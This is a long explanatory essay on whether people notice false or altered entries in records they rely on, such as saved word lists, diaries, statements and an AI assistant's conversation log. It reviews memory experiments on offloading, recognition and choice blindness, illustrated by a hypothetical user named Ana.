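In this illustration, 96% of false entries feel unfamiliar to Ana. If she remembers 70% of true entries, the other 30% feel unfamiliar too, so unfamiliarity multiplies the odds that an entry is false by 0.96 ÷ 0.30, or 3.2. If relying heavily on the record has reduced the share she remembers to 30%, then 70% of true entries feel unfamiliar, and the multiplier falls to 0.96 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4.

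How much this matters depends on how many entries are false to begin with.

| Share of entries that are false | Chance that an unfamiliar entry is false, if she remembers 70% of true entries | The same, if she remembers 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 0.14% |
| 1 in 20 | about 14% | about 7% |

If 50 of 1,000 entries are false, about 48 of those feel unfamiliar to Ana. With the better memory, 285 of the 950 true entries also feel unfamiliar, so about 48 of the 333 unfamiliar entries are false. With the poorer memory, about 48 of 713 unfamiliar entries are false.

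The 96% and 70% match what Risko and colleagues found when they tested people without their saved lists, but the other figures are invented. Those people were remembering unrelated words from the same session, whereas Ana is remembering a conversation from some weeks ago. The 96% is also high for Ana's case, because it comes from completely new words. A false entry about a real conversation is more like a word from an earlier list, which people in that experiment rejected only 65% of the time. If we replace the 96% with 65% and keep the better memory, an entry's unfamiliarity multiplies the odds that it is false by about 2.2, and the 14% becomes 10%.

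A memory that contradicts the entry would change the odds much more. If Ana would have such a memory for 40% of false entries and, by mistake, for 1% of true ones, the multiplier is 40. The chance that this entry is false then rises to about 68% if one entry in 20 is false, and to nearly 4% if only one in 1,000 is. Losing memories like this could be a more serious consequence of reliance than the drop from 3.2 to 1.4.

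Accepting an unfamiliar entry can be reasonable when false entries are rare. If one entry in 1,000 is false and Ana rejects everything she doesn't recognise, she throws out about 300 true entries for every false one, even with the better memory. Jaeger (2012) makes a similar argument about tests in which people judge whether they have encountered an item before. A good outside source should sometimes overrule a person's own memory. Used ideally, advice known to be right 75% of the time would raise a d′ of 1.0 to 1.53. Selmeczy and Dobbins (2012), in *Metacognitive Awareness and Adaptive Recognition Biases*, note that earlier research had focused on the harm misleading sources do.

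### When does trust become a weakness?

An entry can be likely enough to be true that believing it is justified, but acting on it unchecked is not. If believing the false entry would cost Ana the full 4,000 euros, a 0.3% chance of falsehood gives her an expected loss of about 13 euros, which is worth two minutes' search for the contractor's quote. For a 10-euro lunch, the expected loss is about 3 cents, so she can reasonably skip the check. Accepting every entry out of habit is therefore most dangerous for the few with a lot at stake.

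Those may also be the entries most likely to be false. A record could be wrong once in 1,000 entries overall but much more often in entries about money disputes, where speakers hedge, the AI summarizes hints as promises, and somebody might gain from changing the log. Ana can learn little about the accuracy of those entries from months of correct meeting times.

Trust also goes wrong when people keep the habit after circumstances change. Michaelian (2012), in *Metacognition and Endorsement*, divides belief formation into a process that produces information and another that decides whether to accept it. Accepting everything is fine if the source is perfect, since any rule for accepting information then gives equally true beliefs, but the rule matters a great deal when the source is poor. In Michaelian's example, a source is right only 40% of the time. If a person accepted 80% of its accurate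 items and rejected 80% of its inaccurate ones, more than 70% of the resulting beliefs would be true. If the person accepted 75% of the accurate items but rejected only 35% of the inaccurate ones, about 43% would be true, hardly better than the source.

Michaelian argues that people save time by using a fixed, automatic rule in ordinary circumstances and switching to slower scrutiny in unusual ones. That works only if they can tell when circumstances are unusual. If a product update made Ana's assistant less accurate, or someone got into her account, the answers would sound the same as before.

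Ana also judges the assistant's accuracy from the errors she notices. If 50 of 1,000 entries are false and she catches 10 of them, she will think one entry in 100 is false when the actual rate is one in 20. She will then have less reason to check the next entry about money, and if she doesn't check it, she won't find out that her estimate was too low.

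## Do people notice a word added to a list they saved?

The most direct evidence on whether people notice inserted entries comes from three experiments by Risko and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Students saved lists of words in a computer file, and a researcher secretly added a word to one of the lists. Most of the students accepted it. The experiments involved no AI, but the file, like Ana's log, let the students look up what they had heard instead of remembering it.

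### How the researchers altered the file

In Experiment 1, 72 students each sat at a desk with a partition between them and the researcher. They heard between 17 and 21 unrelated words through loudspeakers, four seconds apart, and typed each one into a text file. The researcher then switched off the student's screen from another computer, and the student counted backwards aloud by sevens for 30 seconds. When the screen came back on, the student wrote the list out on paper and could consult the open file while doing so. Beside each word, the student rated how confident they were of having heard it, from 0% to 100%.

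After three rounds like this, the students had used the file for more than 50 words without anyone interfering. In the fourth round, while each student was counting, the researcher typed an extra word into the file. It went at the top of the list for half the students and in the middle for the other half. The lists varied in length, so one extra line would not stand out.

The researchers then asked the student four questions. The first three were whether anything had stood out about the experiment, any of the lists, and the final list. For the fourth, they said they might have added a word to the final list and asked the student to pick it out.

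Risko and colleagues meant this to be a fairly easy test. Typing a word helps people remember it, and the students got their file back in less than a minute. The added word was unrelated in meaning to the others, so nobody would confuse it with a similar word they had heard.

### How many people noticed?

All 72 students wrote down the added word. Their confidence in it averaged 79% when it was in the middle of the list and 46% when it was at the top, compared with 89% for the words they had heard in that round.

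The 79% is close to the 81% that other students gave to a real word in the middle position. The students were less sure of first words in general, giving real ones 70%, which partly explains the lower figure for the top position. The 46% is also an average of widely varying answers, with about as many students giving the word more than 80% as giving it 20% or less.

After the researchers admitted that they might have added a word, 28% of the students identified it when it was in the middle of the list and 53% when it was at the top. A random guess would be right about 5% of the time, so if everyone who didn't know guessed at random, about 24% and 51% knew. The students who chose wrongly picked a word they had heard and typed a few minutes earlier.

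Experiment 2 had 40 participants, and the added word was always in the middle of the list. In the first two experiments, the students may have been copying out the file without thinking. In Experiment 3, which had 120 participants, the students instead saw each word in turn and rated whether they had originally heard it, with their file available. Risko and colleagues counted "probably" and "definitely" as endorsement.

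| Share of students who… | Exp. 1, top | Exp. 1, middle | Exp. 2, middle | Exp. 3, top | Exp. 3, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrote down or endorsed the added word, with the file | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% | 78% |
| thought it more likely than not that they had heard it | 47% | 86% | 53% | – | – |
| showed some knowledge of the change when asked about the final list | 44% | 14% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
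| picked it out after learning that there might be an extra word | 53% | 28% | 28% | 27% | 18% |
| later endorsed it without the file | – | – | 60% | 50% | 45% |

The 100% figures overstate how many people believed the word. In Experiment 1, 19 students wrote it down but gave it 0% confidence, and 17 of them had it at the top of their list. They may have thought the task was to copy whatever the file contained, and there was no penalty for a wrong word. Still, copying an entry despite doubting it could cause trouble outside a laboratory. If Ana doubts the 4,000 euros but copies the figure into her budget anyway, the budget won't show her doubt.

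The 78% in Experiment 3 is a better estimate of how often students accepted the added word. Most were confident, as about three-quarters of all the students chose "definitely". Students said "yes" to real words 98% of the time. But habit may have inflated the 78%, because every word on the screen in the first three rounds was real, so a student who always answered "definitely" would have been right every time in those rounds. Pereira and colleagues avoided this problem by telling people to type only the words they thought they had originally seen, and 65–78% of those who got no warning still typed the added one. Both studies come from the same laboratory, so an independent replication would be useful.

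Few students who rejected the added word mentioned it. In Experiment 3, about 22% rejected it with the file at hand, nearly all of them choosing "definitely not", but only 5% showed any knowledge of the change when the researchers asked about the final list. Perhaps the others assumed they had made a typing mistake. If an owner disbelieves an entry but says nothing, it stays in the record, where she or her assistant may come across it again.

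Some of those who accepted the word may have hesitated. In Experiment 3, students who said "yes" to an added word in the middle took 1.56 seconds on average, against 1.09 seconds for a real word in the same place. This difference is statistically significant under some analyses of the times but not others, so it is weak evidence.

These percentages are imprecise. Each student saw only one added word, because by the time of a second, the researchers would have revealed the trick or the student would have become suspicious. Mean confidence in a word added to the middle was 79% in Experiment 1 but 50% in Experiment 2, although the students had done the same thing up to that point. The apparent advantage of the top position also mostly disappeared in Experiment 3. It seems safe to conclude that most people accept the added word in this situation, but the exact share is uncertain.

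### Does the added word get into memory?

In Experiment 2, Risko and colleagues also tested whether the students would still believe the added word had been on the list once the file was gone. After writing out the final list, the students counted backwards for another 30 seconds and then took a surprise test. Words appeared one at a time, and the students said whether each had been on the final list they had heard. They said "yes" to the added word 60% of the time, to real words from that list 66% of the time, and to completely new words 2.5% of the time.

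The two larger figures are so close that they suggest the students couldn't tell the added word from the real ones. But with 40 students, the 60% is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 43% to 73%. Experiment 3 had three times as many people and showed a clear gap. Without the file, just under half endorsed the added word, compared with 70% for real words and 4% for new ones.

New words are a weak comparison because the students had never seen them, whereas they had seen the added word in their own file a few minutes earlier. In Experiment 2 they had also written it down by hand, so it was bound to feel familiar. Words from the third list are a better comparison, since the students had also seen those during the session. They wrongly placed 40% of the third-list words on the final list in Experiment 2 and 35% in Experiment 3. They wrongly placed the added word there more often, at rates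 of 60% and about 48%, but neither difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

A student who answered "yes" might also have had either of two reasons. They might have falsely remembered a voice reading out the word, or they might have remembered seeing it in the file and reasoned that it must have been on the list. The test can't separate the two because it asked whether the word had been on the list, not whether the student remembered hearing it. Risko and colleagues conclude that many students formed a false memory, but the results firmly support only the weaker claim that many still believed the word had been on the list after they lost access to the file. That belief alone would be a problem for Ana, who could then repeat the figure of 4,000 euros to the contractor without opening her log.

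Noticing the added word early may give some protection against endorsing it later. In Experiment 3, 54% of the students who had endorsed the word with the file at hand endorsed it again without the file, compared with 26% of those who had first rejected it. In Experiment 2, the figures were 76% for students who had given the word at least 50% confidence and 42% for the rest. Tousignant and colleagues' work on discrepancy detection would predict this pattern. However, students who remembered the list well might have been more likely to reject the word both times, in which case the early rejection itself gave no protection.

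About seven of 27 students (26%) rejected the added word while looking at the file, then accepted it a few minutes later. They may have remembered the word but forgotten that they had rejected it.

### Missing and altered entries

Risko and colleagues only added words. Someone who wanted to falsify a record could also delete part of it, and there is some evidence that people find deletions harder to notice. In *Recognition of added and deleted details in scripts*, Maki (1989) had 32 students read six accounts of everyday activities, such as making a meal at home. Each account consisted of 24 actions. Some were general ("She poured the beverages"), while others included an expected detail ("She poured the milk") or an unexpected one ("She poured the champagne").

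Half of the students took a test after ten minutes of number puzzles, and the other half took it a week later. The accounts now had details added to some actions and missing from others. The students knew to expect both kinds of change and judged whether each action was the same as before. Those tested early missed 15% of the additions and 39% of the deletions. Those tested after a week missed 28% of the additions and 66% of the deletions. They called an action "same" about as often when it had lost its detail as when it hadn't changed, so their sensitivity to deletions was roughly zero.

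One explanation is that readers can see an added detail and find it unfamiliar, but nothing on the page reminds them of a missing one. Maki tested this by showing another 32 students both versions of each action side by side and asking which they had read. If the lack of a reminder were the only cause, seeing the detail again should have eliminated the difference. It helped somewhat, but students still did worse when the original had included the detail. After a week, they chose correctly in 52–55% of those cases, barely better than chance.

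Maki suggests that people also overlook deletions because the shorter version is still true. For example, if a woman decided to eat at about 6 p.m., it is also true that she decided what time to eat. Similarly, an entry that kept Ana's "sounds good" but left out her doubts would contain nothing false for her to catch. A dishonest partner or a careless summariser could do more damage by leaving out those doubts than by inventing a sentence.

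Maki's percentages are not directly comparable with those of Risko and colleagues, because her students had no saved file to trust and were looking for changes. The evidence on whether people notice deletions from pictures is mixed. Maki describes a study by Agostinelli and colleagues in which people saw line drawings of objects up to six times and still did no better than chance at noticing that a feature, such as a car's bumper, was missing. But Mondy and Coltheart, in *Detection and identification of change in naturalistic scenes*, report that earlier studies of drawn scenes had conflicting results. In some, people identified missing parts of objects more often than added parts, and in others they did better with added objects than with missing ones.

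The closest evidence on altered details in this line of work comes from Tousignant and colleagues, whose readers rarely mentioned a changed hair colour. Risko and colleagues compare their results with research on "memory blindness", in which people fail to notice changes to their own earlier statements.

### Would people do better or worse in daily life?

Risko and colleagues think their experiments almost certainly underestimate the problem, mainly because the delay was short. People may open a file days, months or years after saving it, and there is evidence that misleading information has more effect when it arrives later. Maki's results support their point about delay, since the share of missed additions nearly doubled within a week.

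Another reason for pessimism is that false entries can fit the rest of the record. Risko and colleagues suspect that their added word went unnoticed more easily because it was one random word among others. They think "apple" would have stood out in a list of words about sleep, but they would still expect people to accept "sleep" there. When a summariser records a discussion of a price as an agreement on that price, the error is much more like "sleep" than "apple" because it fits the subject.

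The students had also typed every word themselves, while Ana doesn't write her own log. She has no memory of writing the entries around a false one, and she expects to find entries she hasn't seen before, so an unfamiliar entry should seem less odd to her than an unfamiliar word did to the students. Her advantage is that she may know her assistant makes mistakes, whereas the students had little reason to doubt a file they had made a minute earlier.

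The best reason for optimism is that the words meant nothing to the students, who had no reason to think about a word like "lunchtime" afterward. Ana would probably think again about a conversation about spending 4,000 euros, and perhaps discuss it with her brother, which would tend to strengthen her memory of it. Her brother might also remember that she was undecided. A large bill would also give her a reason to check, which the students didn't have.

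Maki's results offer some indirect support. Averaged over both tests, the students missed only 12% of unexpected additions but about a third of expected ones. A record of Ana agreeing on the spot should surprise her if she never spends that kind of money without thinking it over overnight, but it might not if she had been planning to hire him anyway.

None of these experiments tested events that mattered to the participants, so this protection is plausible but untested. It would also cover only some of what a total-recall assistant keeps. People are unlikely to go over a dosing interval or a promise to book a venue until they need it, and such details can matter a great deal then. The word lists may be a better model for those entries than they first appear.

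### Missed insertions are not an effect of reliance

Everyone in the three experiments typed the words expecting to have the file later. No comparison group studied the same lists without expecting to have the file and then saw the same added word. The experiments therefore show that people miss insertions, but not whether relying on a file makes them miss more.

Risko and colleagues' conclusion that offloading "leaves us vulnerable" is still correct in one sense. Keeping a file creates the risk that someone will tamper with it, and that would be true even if the students' memories were as good as ever.

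Poor memory doesn't seem to be the main reason the students accepted the word. In Experiment 3, they endorsed 4% of new words from memory alone, but endorsed a new word about 78% of the time when it was in their file. The two tests differed in other ways, including the habit of answering "yes", but the students could clearly recognise most new words as new. They mostly gave the file more weight than their own sense that a word was unfamiliar. People who had never relied on the file might have done the same.

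Relying on the file was reasonable. The students accepted 98% of the real words with the file and 70% without it. At those rates, on a list of 20 real words and one false one, they would make about one mistake with the tampered file (0.4 real words missed and 0.78 false ones accepted) and about six without any file. The comparison is rough because the test without the file came later and was harder. It also counts all mistakes equally, although some would harm Ana far more than others.

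Other studies have compared people who expected to have their lists with people who did not. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, found that those who expected their lists recalled fewer real words and more false ones that fitted the list. In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, people who expected their list wrongly recalled 2.60 words on average, against 1.15 for the others, though the researchers considered the numbers too small to analyse. Both results are for unaided recall, so they don't show whether people who expect their list are also worse at spotting a false word in it. To test this, researchers would have to tell some people that they won't get their file back, and then give them an altered one anyway.

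## Does relying on a record make false entries harder to catch?

Pereira and colleagues ran almost exactly this test in their third experiment, with 160 people online. As in Risko and colleagues' experiments, participants first had three ordinary rounds with a file of words they had typed. Before the fourth list, the researchers told half of them that they would have the file as usual and the other half that they would not. Everyone still typed the words and then got the file back, with an extra word halfway down.

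| | Expected to have the file | Did not expect to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the inserted word | 66% | 44% |
| Reported the real word just before it | 94% | 91% |
| Thought, when asked, that the researchers had added a word | 58% | 66% |
| Picked out the inserted word | 54% | 75% |

People who relied on the file were more likely to accept the false word and less likely to identify it afterwards. This is direct evidence that reliance makes people miss more false entries, but with 80 people in each group, the true gap in acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 37 percentage points.

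Reliance explains only part of the problem, since 44% of the people who had not counted on the file also accepted the false word. If the same figures held for people in Ana's position, about two-thirds of those who accept a false entry would have accepted it even if they had not relied on the assistant.

In this experiment, "reliance" meant only that one group expected to have the file for one list, which both groups studied a few minutes before the test. Both groups had used the file for three rounds and had equal reason to trust it. The experiment therefore can't show what months of using an assistant would do.

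### Could surprise explain the difference?

Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that the people who had been told they would not have the file might have wondered why it suddenly appeared. Their surprise could have made them suspicious, and so more willing to believe that someone had tampered with the list. In that case, the experiment shows the effect of an odd event during the test and provides little evidence about reliance.

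Some of the results count against this explanation. The surprised group was only slightly more likely to think the researchers had added a word, and the difference could be due to chance. But the researchers asked about this late, and the question told both groups that there might be an extra word. The surprised group was also much better at picking out the added word. Suspicion alone wouldn't tell them which word was false, although it might make them read the list more carefully.

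If the surprised group was only more suspicious, and no better at telling true words from false ones, it should also have rejected more of the real words. By the signal detection formula, a fall in acceptance from 66% to 44% for the false word would then go with a fall from 94% to about 84% for real words. The actual figure was 91%, which suggests that the surprised group was better at telling the words apart. But in a sample of 80 people, a true rate of 84% could just about produce a result of 91%.

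Participants who said they had relied more on the file during the test were also more likely to report the inserted word. This is only a correlation, and it is weak evidence because participants described their reliance after the test. Someone who had just spotted a false word might infer that she had been using her own memory.

### How much memory do people lose?

If the effect is real, the obvious explanation is that people memorise less when they expect to have a record. The best-known evidence is a 2011 study by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, in which people remembered trivia facts less well when a computer had saved them than when it had deleted them (described in Fellers, 2024, *Effects of Offloading on Concurrent Prospective Memory Tasks*).

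Sparrow's study has a mixed record. A 2018 project that repeated prominent social-science experiments could not reproduce one of its experiments, but that experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, not whether people forget what they have saved. McGill University's *digital amnesia has been exaggerated* argues that talk of "digital amnesia" rests on a foundational study that replicates poorly and on a term from people with something to sell. The security company Kaspersky Lab was one promoter of the term and, according to *media technology and the sins of memory*, offered online tests for the supposed condition.

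The basic finding no longer depends on that study. In later experiments with word lists, people recalled far fewer words when they had expected to have their list but had to do without it. Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues (2025) report in *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?* that the effect size (Cohen's d) in such experiments is often 0.8 or more, which is large by the usual convention. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, and it differs from d′.

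But those experiments tested free recall. Ana's check on her assistant's answer depends on recognition, so researchers also have to test that.

Kelly and colleagues ran five experiments with 423 participants in all. After three rounds with their lists available, participants studied two more lists, knowing they would lose one but expecting to have the other. They then took a recognition test on each list, with neither list available. Each test mixed the words they had studied with an equal number of new ones.

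| Experiment | People | Studied words recognised: expected the list / did not | New words wrongly accepted: expected the list / did not | Effect size for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 82% / 85% | 9% / 8% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 55 | 82% / 86% | 14% / 14% | 0.28 |
| 3a | 90 | 83% / 85% | 12% / 11% | 0.15 |
| 3b | 121 | 83% / 86% | 15% / 13% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 118 | 75% / 81% | 16% / 15% | 0.40 |

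Sensitivity was lower in every experiment when people had expected the list, although in Experiments 1 and 3a the difference could be due to chance. The combined effect size was 0.28, about a third of what counts as large. In Experiment 2, expecting the list lowered people's scores by about one word out of 30.

The new words are the closest thing in these tests to false entries, and people accepted at most two percentage points more of them when they had expected the list. A memory loss this small would mostly make Ana doubt a few more true entries. It seems unlikely to have produced the 22-point gap that Pereira and colleagues found. Some of that gap probably came from how people weighed the file against their memory, rather than from the memory itself.

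Kelly's participants may have lost little because they didn't rely much on the list they expected to have. In Experiment 1, only 13% said they had planned to depend on it mostly or entirely, compared with 77% in an earlier study of recall. Perhaps they found recognition easy enough without the list. Kelly and colleagues leave open whether the loss would be larger if people relied on their lists as heavily as they do for recall. An owner who has stopped trying to remember conversations might be more like the participants in the recall studies.

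The kind of memory people lost may also matter more than the amount. In Experiments 2, 3a and 3b, participants said whether they specifically remembered seeing a word or just knew it had been there. They reported specific memories less often when they had expected to have the list, by about five percentage points in Experiment 3a and three in 3b. How often they just knew didn't clearly change, but the experiments couldn't establish that the two kinds of memory were affected differently. Specific memories matter most for catching a false entry because they might contradict it.

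Experiment 4 tested whether sensitivity fell because people studied less. Participants chose how long to look at each word, and spent 3.0 seconds on average when they expected to have the list and 3.3 seconds when they didn't. The shorter time explained less than a quarter of the loss in sensitivity. Participants may also have used the time differently, for example by rehearsing the words less.

The same experiment suggests that people underrate their ability to recognise things. Before the tests without a list, participants predicted they would get about half the answers right, but they got about 80% right. Some may not have realised that guessing would give 50%. Still, a person who trusts her memory so little would find it easy to explain away an entry she didn't recognise.

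People showed no sign of becoming more credulous once the list was gone. If anything, those who had expected to have it were slightly less willing to say that they had seen any given word. Kelly and colleagues say the shift went the other way, but by their formula, the positive scores they report mean more caution. Any extra willingness to accept false entries would therefore have to come from having the record at hand.

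### False entries that resemble the truth

The new words in Kelly's tests had no particular connection with the list, so they were fairly easy to reject. A false entry in an AI-kept record is more likely to resemble something that happened. Two experiments in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* come closer to that situation, and relying on a list impaired performance much more in them than in Kelly's tests.

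In each experiment, 40 participants typed a list of 48 words from eight categories. The new words in the recognition test came from the same categories. In Experiment 1, participants who had expected to have their list available correctly recognised 68% of the studied words and wrongly accepted 20% of the new ones. Those who knew they would not have it recognised 85% of the studied words and wrongly accepted 11% of the new ones. Experiment 2 gave nearly the same results.

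The difference is large enough to matter to someone deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar entry. If one entry in 20 is false, the recognition rates from Kelly's Experiment 2 imply that an entry Ana doesn't recognise has a 24% chance of being false when she hasn't relied on the record, and 20% when she has. With the rates for words from the same categories, the chance falls from 24% to 12%, so her failure to recognise an entry is only half as informative when she has relied on the record.

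Similarity may not be the only reason for the larger effect. These participants took the recognition test straight after trying to recall the list. Those who had memorised the words recalled more of them, and recalling a word helps a person recognise it later. The list was also longer than Kelly's. An experiment that changed only the similarity of the new words would show more clearly how much similarity matters.

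Lu and colleagues found a related problem when people had to recall their lists unaided. The words in each list were all related to a word that wasn't on it. After hearing or reading "bed", "rest" and "awake", for example, many people remember "sleep". In the first two experiments, with 40 students each, every participant wrote down two lists at once, one in red and one in blue. They put one list in a folder, which they expected to be able to consult, and the other in an envelope, which they knew they couldn't. In the last round, the researchers told them not to open the folder either.

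| Experiment | Studied words recalled: expected the list / did not | Recalled the missing word: expected the list / did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 42% / 78% | 38% / 10% |
| 1b | 46% / 73% | 35% / 13% |
| 2 | 48% / 71% | 40% / 21% |

The effect remained in Experiment 2, in which 80 participants studied one list at a time. This design ruled out two other explanations, that the lists had competed with each other during recall and that people had gradually learned to avoid the missing word on the lists they had to memorise. Relying on the list also increased other errors related to its theme, but not unrelated ones. Participants produced 16 other related false words when they had expected to have the list and three when they hadn't. The counts for unrelated false words were 12 and 11.

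Lu and colleagues explain this with fuzzy-trace theory, the idea that people store the gist of an experience, or its general meaning, separately from its exact details. The gist forms with little effort, but the details fade unless people work to keep them. Someone who expects to have a list later still learns that it was about sleep, but is less able to reject the word "sleep" by noticing that she doesn't remember seeing it. In the same way, Ana might remember the gist of her conversation with the contractor but forget that she put off the decision.

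This suggests that relying on a record makes plausible false entries the most dangerous kind. That is an inference, because Lu's participants produced the false words themselves, without a record in front of them. When they could consult their lists, which were accurate, they almost never wrote down the missing word, so a good record prevents this kind of error. To test the inference, researchers would need to insert a word like "sleep" into the lists and compare people who had counted on having their lists with people who hadn't.

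Lu and colleagues also think that keeping the gist could help people notice an entry that is flagrantly out of place. Ana would presumably object if she read in her log that she had hired the contractor to build a swimming pool. But people may lose some of the gist as well. In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, people who had expected to have their list available recalled words from fewer of its categories. That list mixed words from eight categories in random order, whereas each of Lu's lists had a single strong theme. A day's conversations are probably more like the eight-category list, so people may not catch every entry that is clearly out of place.

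Research on screenshots suggests the same, though the cause may be different. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists find smartphone screenshots can cause a profound degree of "digital amnesia"*, describes seven experiments by Sophia Fabrizio, Rebecca Lurie and Deanne Westerman. Students looked at artworks on their phones and took screenshots of some of them. They later had to pick each original from a set that included two very similar decoys, much as a record's owner might have to tell a true version of an event from an altered one. In the second experiment, students chose correctly for 78% of the artworks they had only viewed and 69.5% of those they had screenshotted.

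Participants were also bad at remembering which images they had captured. When asked whether they had viewed or captured an artwork, they were right about 71.3% of the viewed ones but only 53.5% of the captured ones, hardly better than guessing. Someone who can't remember whether she saved a picture will also struggle to notice a picture in her archive that she didn't save.

The researchers think that people stop paying attention once they have captured something, and doubt that the students were deliberately relying on their phones to remember the images. An earlier poster from the same laboratory, Hartl, Fabrizio and colleagues' *Digital Amnesia* (2024), reported a very large average memory impairment, with an effect size of 1.35, and none of the benefits expected if people were freeing up mental effort for other things. If losing attention is the cause, the impairment may depend on a person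 doing something to capture the moment. Smart glasses that save a scene after a double tap could then impair memory, while a pendant that records all day might not.

### Can people avoid the cost by trying to remember?

If relying on a record weakens memory because people choose to make less effort, they should be able to prevent this by choosing to make more. In a 2021 study by Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, people who had to rely heavily on an external aid made up for almost all of the memory loss when they knew a memory test was coming. This suggests that Ana could wear her assistant and remember the conversation nearly as well as she would without it, if she meant to remember it.

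Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Cognitive Offloading Impairs Memory Accuracy in an Intention Offloading Task*, people handled images and set reminders for what they had to do with some of them. They later recognised the images with reminders less accurately, whether or not the researchers had announced the memory test. Dolan reports a similar impairment for screenshots, even when students were warned about the test. It also made no difference whether the students expected the test that day or in a month. If they had been deliberately relying on their screenshots, they should have relied on them more over the longer delay.

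These results may not contradict each other, because the tasks were different and a student who is told about a test may still do nothing special to prepare. But it seems too optimistic to assume that people can cancel the effect just by knowing about it.

People put less effort into remembering information when they trust the record of it. Pereira and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Storm and Stone in which saving one list helped people remember the next, apparently because the saved list no longer interfered. The benefit disappeared when participants had seen the saving process fail, presumably because they had gone back to keeping the first list in their heads. So the fewer mistakes people see an assistant make, the less reason they have to remember things for themselves, and the less they will have to check an entry against when it is wrong.

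### Is it a weaker memory or a weaker skill?

All the drawbacks described so far concern particular things that people had saved. If Ana makes no effort to remember the conversation on 3 March, she may never remember it well, but that doesn't mean she has become worse at remembering conversations in general. If she had a lasting loss of skill, she would also have trouble remembering a conversation that no device had recorded, even when she tried hard. The stronger claim, that the skill itself declines, appears in headlines such as "How the Internet is ruining your memory".

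The experiments with word lists offer some evidence against a rapid loss of skill. In Experiment 2, Lu's participants had their lists available for three rounds, then recalled 71% of the words when they knew they would have to do without the list. Kelly's participants also did better as soon as they knew they would lose the list, so people could evidently still memorise words when they had a reason to. These experiments can't rule out a small decline, because they had no comparison group that had never had a list. A few lists in one session are also weak evidence about the effects of three years with a pendant.

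Recent work on reminders comes closer to measuring a skill. Fellers studied prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right moment. Students sorted or rated words on a screen while watching for two kinds of word, such as those with a double letter. They pressed the space bar when they saw one. In some rounds, one of the two kinds was marked with bold and underlined letters, and students caught 93% of the marked words.

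In a second phase, without the markings, the students caught only 24% of the kind of word that had been marked, compared with 39% when they had practised without any help. A larger experiment found a similar difference, but one of its two groups produced almost identical figures to the earlier experiment, so it may not be separate evidence. Another experiment, with four kinds of word to watch for, found no significant difference. The reminders did not visibly help students catch the kind of word they still had to remember themselves. When the reminder also told them to press the space bar, they did worse on the other kind, catching 41% instead of 59%.

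*Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) reports on the published version of this work, by Fellers and Benjamin Storm. It describes two experiments, the same sizes as the two that found a disadvantage. Fellers and Storm conclude that reminders can undermine the practice people need to develop lasting memory skills. This fits the results, but it describes a failure to gain a skill rather than the loss of one. The students who had help missed a few minutes of practice at spotting a certain kind of word, and nobody showed that they had become worse at anything they could do before.

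Missed practice could still add up, so a person who lets an assistant record every appointment and promise from the age of 20 might never become as good at remembering them as she otherwise would have. As Setionago notes, the experiments don't show whether long-term reliance on digital reminders has similar effects. It would be hard to find out by comparing heavy users with everyone else, because people whose memory is already failing have the most reason to use an assistant. Researchers would need to measure people's memory before those people started using one, then test them later on events it hadn't recorded.

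## Do people notice changes to their own statements, diaries and photographs?

People might be more careful with a record of their own lives than with a list of unrelated words. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested this by altering people's statements, diaries and photographs. None of their studies compared people who rely heavily on records with people who don't, so they can't show whether relying on records makes people miss more changes.

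### Changes to what people chose or said

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed 13% of the 354 switches at once, and no more than 26% when later reports were included. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the wrong face had. The researchers call the failure to notice these switches "choice blindness".

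Some people may have noticed but kept quiet, though Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed that the effect was real. People may also have hardly cared which stranger they had picked. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) reviews later experiments that used choices that matter more. In one, passers-by in a park filled in a survey of their moral and political views on a trick clipboard, which reversed the meaning of some statements but kept the answers. People failed to notice more than half the time. In another, passers-by talked to two strangers in a city centre and later picked them out of photo line-ups. When the researchers presented a different face as the one they had picked, over 40% failed to notice.

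Cochran (2015), in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, applied the method to witness statements. In an online experiment, 165 students watched a three-minute slideshow of a theft and answered ten questions about it, such as how tall the thief was. They later saw their answers again, with three shifted by four points on a 15-point scale, which was two inches for the thief's height. When the students took the questions a second time, their answers to the altered items moved about one point in the direction of the change. They kept the same answer for 59% of the unaltered items and 39% of the altered ones. Cochran calls this effect memory blindness.

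Only 4% of these students mentioned anything related to the changes when Cochran asked whether the study had seemed odd. A broader count gives 36%, but it includes everyone who picked the study's true purpose from four options, and a quarter would pick it by guessing. The low rate is unsurprising because few witnesses could be sure of a stranger's height to within two inches. Cochran also chose the direction of most changes at random, so some moved a wrong answer closer to the truth.

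Half the students thought they were reviewing another participant's answers. By one measure, their memories changed more than those of the students who thought the answers were their own, but a second measure showed no difference. Cochran suggests that people may object when a record misreports what they said, but may accept that another witness saw things differently. So people don't necessarily believe a record more when it is their own.

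In 2016 Cochran, Greenspan, Bogart and Loftus published an experiment with a more obvious change. People watched a man steal a stereo from a car and chose a suspect from six photographs. The researchers then showed some of them a different face and presented it as their choice, and over half failed to notice. When these people saw the line-up again, 54% of those who had missed the switch changed their answer, compared with 13% of those who had noticed it. Most of those who changed chose the face the researchers had shown them. Noticing the switch may have kept people from changing their answer, or, as with the added words on saved lists, people with clearer memories may have been more likely both to notice the switch and to keep their answer.

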